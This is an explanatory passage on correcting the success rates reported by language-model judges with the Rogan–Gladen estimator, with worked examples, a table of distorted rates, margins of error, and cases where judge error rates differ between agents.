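Once a builder knows a judge's error rates, they can correct the success rates it reports. Let a be the false-acceptance rate and r the false-rejection rate. The judge accepts most of the right answers and some of the wrong ones:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − r) + (1 − true rate) × a

Solving for the true rate gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for language-model judges:

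true rate = (measured rate − a) / (1 − a − r)

Suppose people label 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The judge rejects 10 of the right answers and accepts 30 of the wrong ones, so r is 0.10 and a is 0.30. It then judges 1,000 new answers from the same agent and accepts 600. The corrected success rate is:

(0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.10) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%

The judge made the agent look ten points better than it was. The size and direction of the error depend on how good the agent is:

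| True success rate | Rate this judge would report |
|---|---|
| 20% | 42% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

This judge overstates the accuracy of weak agents, because they give more wrong answers that it can accept by mistake, and understates the accuracy of strong ones. If an agent's true accuracy rose from 50% to 90%, its measured accuracy would rise by only 24 points.

The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one because the error rates are estimates. Lee and colleagues' formula for the margin of error gives a 95% range of 39% to 60%. Someone who ignored the judge's mistakes would report 60% with a range of 57% to 63%, which looks precise but excludes the corrected figure. Judging an unlimited number of answers would only narrow the corrected range to about 18 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels. The 100 wrong answers account for more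 than twice as much of that uncertainty as the 100 right ones, so the builder should label more wrong answers next.

The correction matters most when what the judge counts is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a judge that decides whether two reviews of a paper make the same criticism. The judge recognized 87.1% of the matching pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others. With those error rates, the correction leaves a measured match rate of 20% unchanged but lowers one of 5% to about 2%. A judge that looks for faults can instead report too few. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes one that found only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect, so when that judge reports no defects, there may still be some.

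The formula becomes unreliable when a judge can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, because it divides by 1 − a − r. This number is 0.60 in the example and 0 for a judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. As it approaches 0, small mistakes in the estimated error rates cause large mistakes in the corrected score.

The error rates may also differ from one agent to another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged two models' answers to biology questions. The value of 1 − a − r was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's. In one of the paper's comparisons, using the same error rates for both models made the better one appear worse, with high apparent confidence.

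Suppose the agent in the example is agent A, and agent B is also right 50% of the time. B's wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge accepts 40% of them instead of 30%. B's measured rate is 65%, five points above A's. Correcting it with A's error rates widens the false lead to eight points:

(0.65 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.10) = 58%

With error rates estimated from B's own answers, the lead disappears:

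(0.65 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40 − 0.10) = 50%
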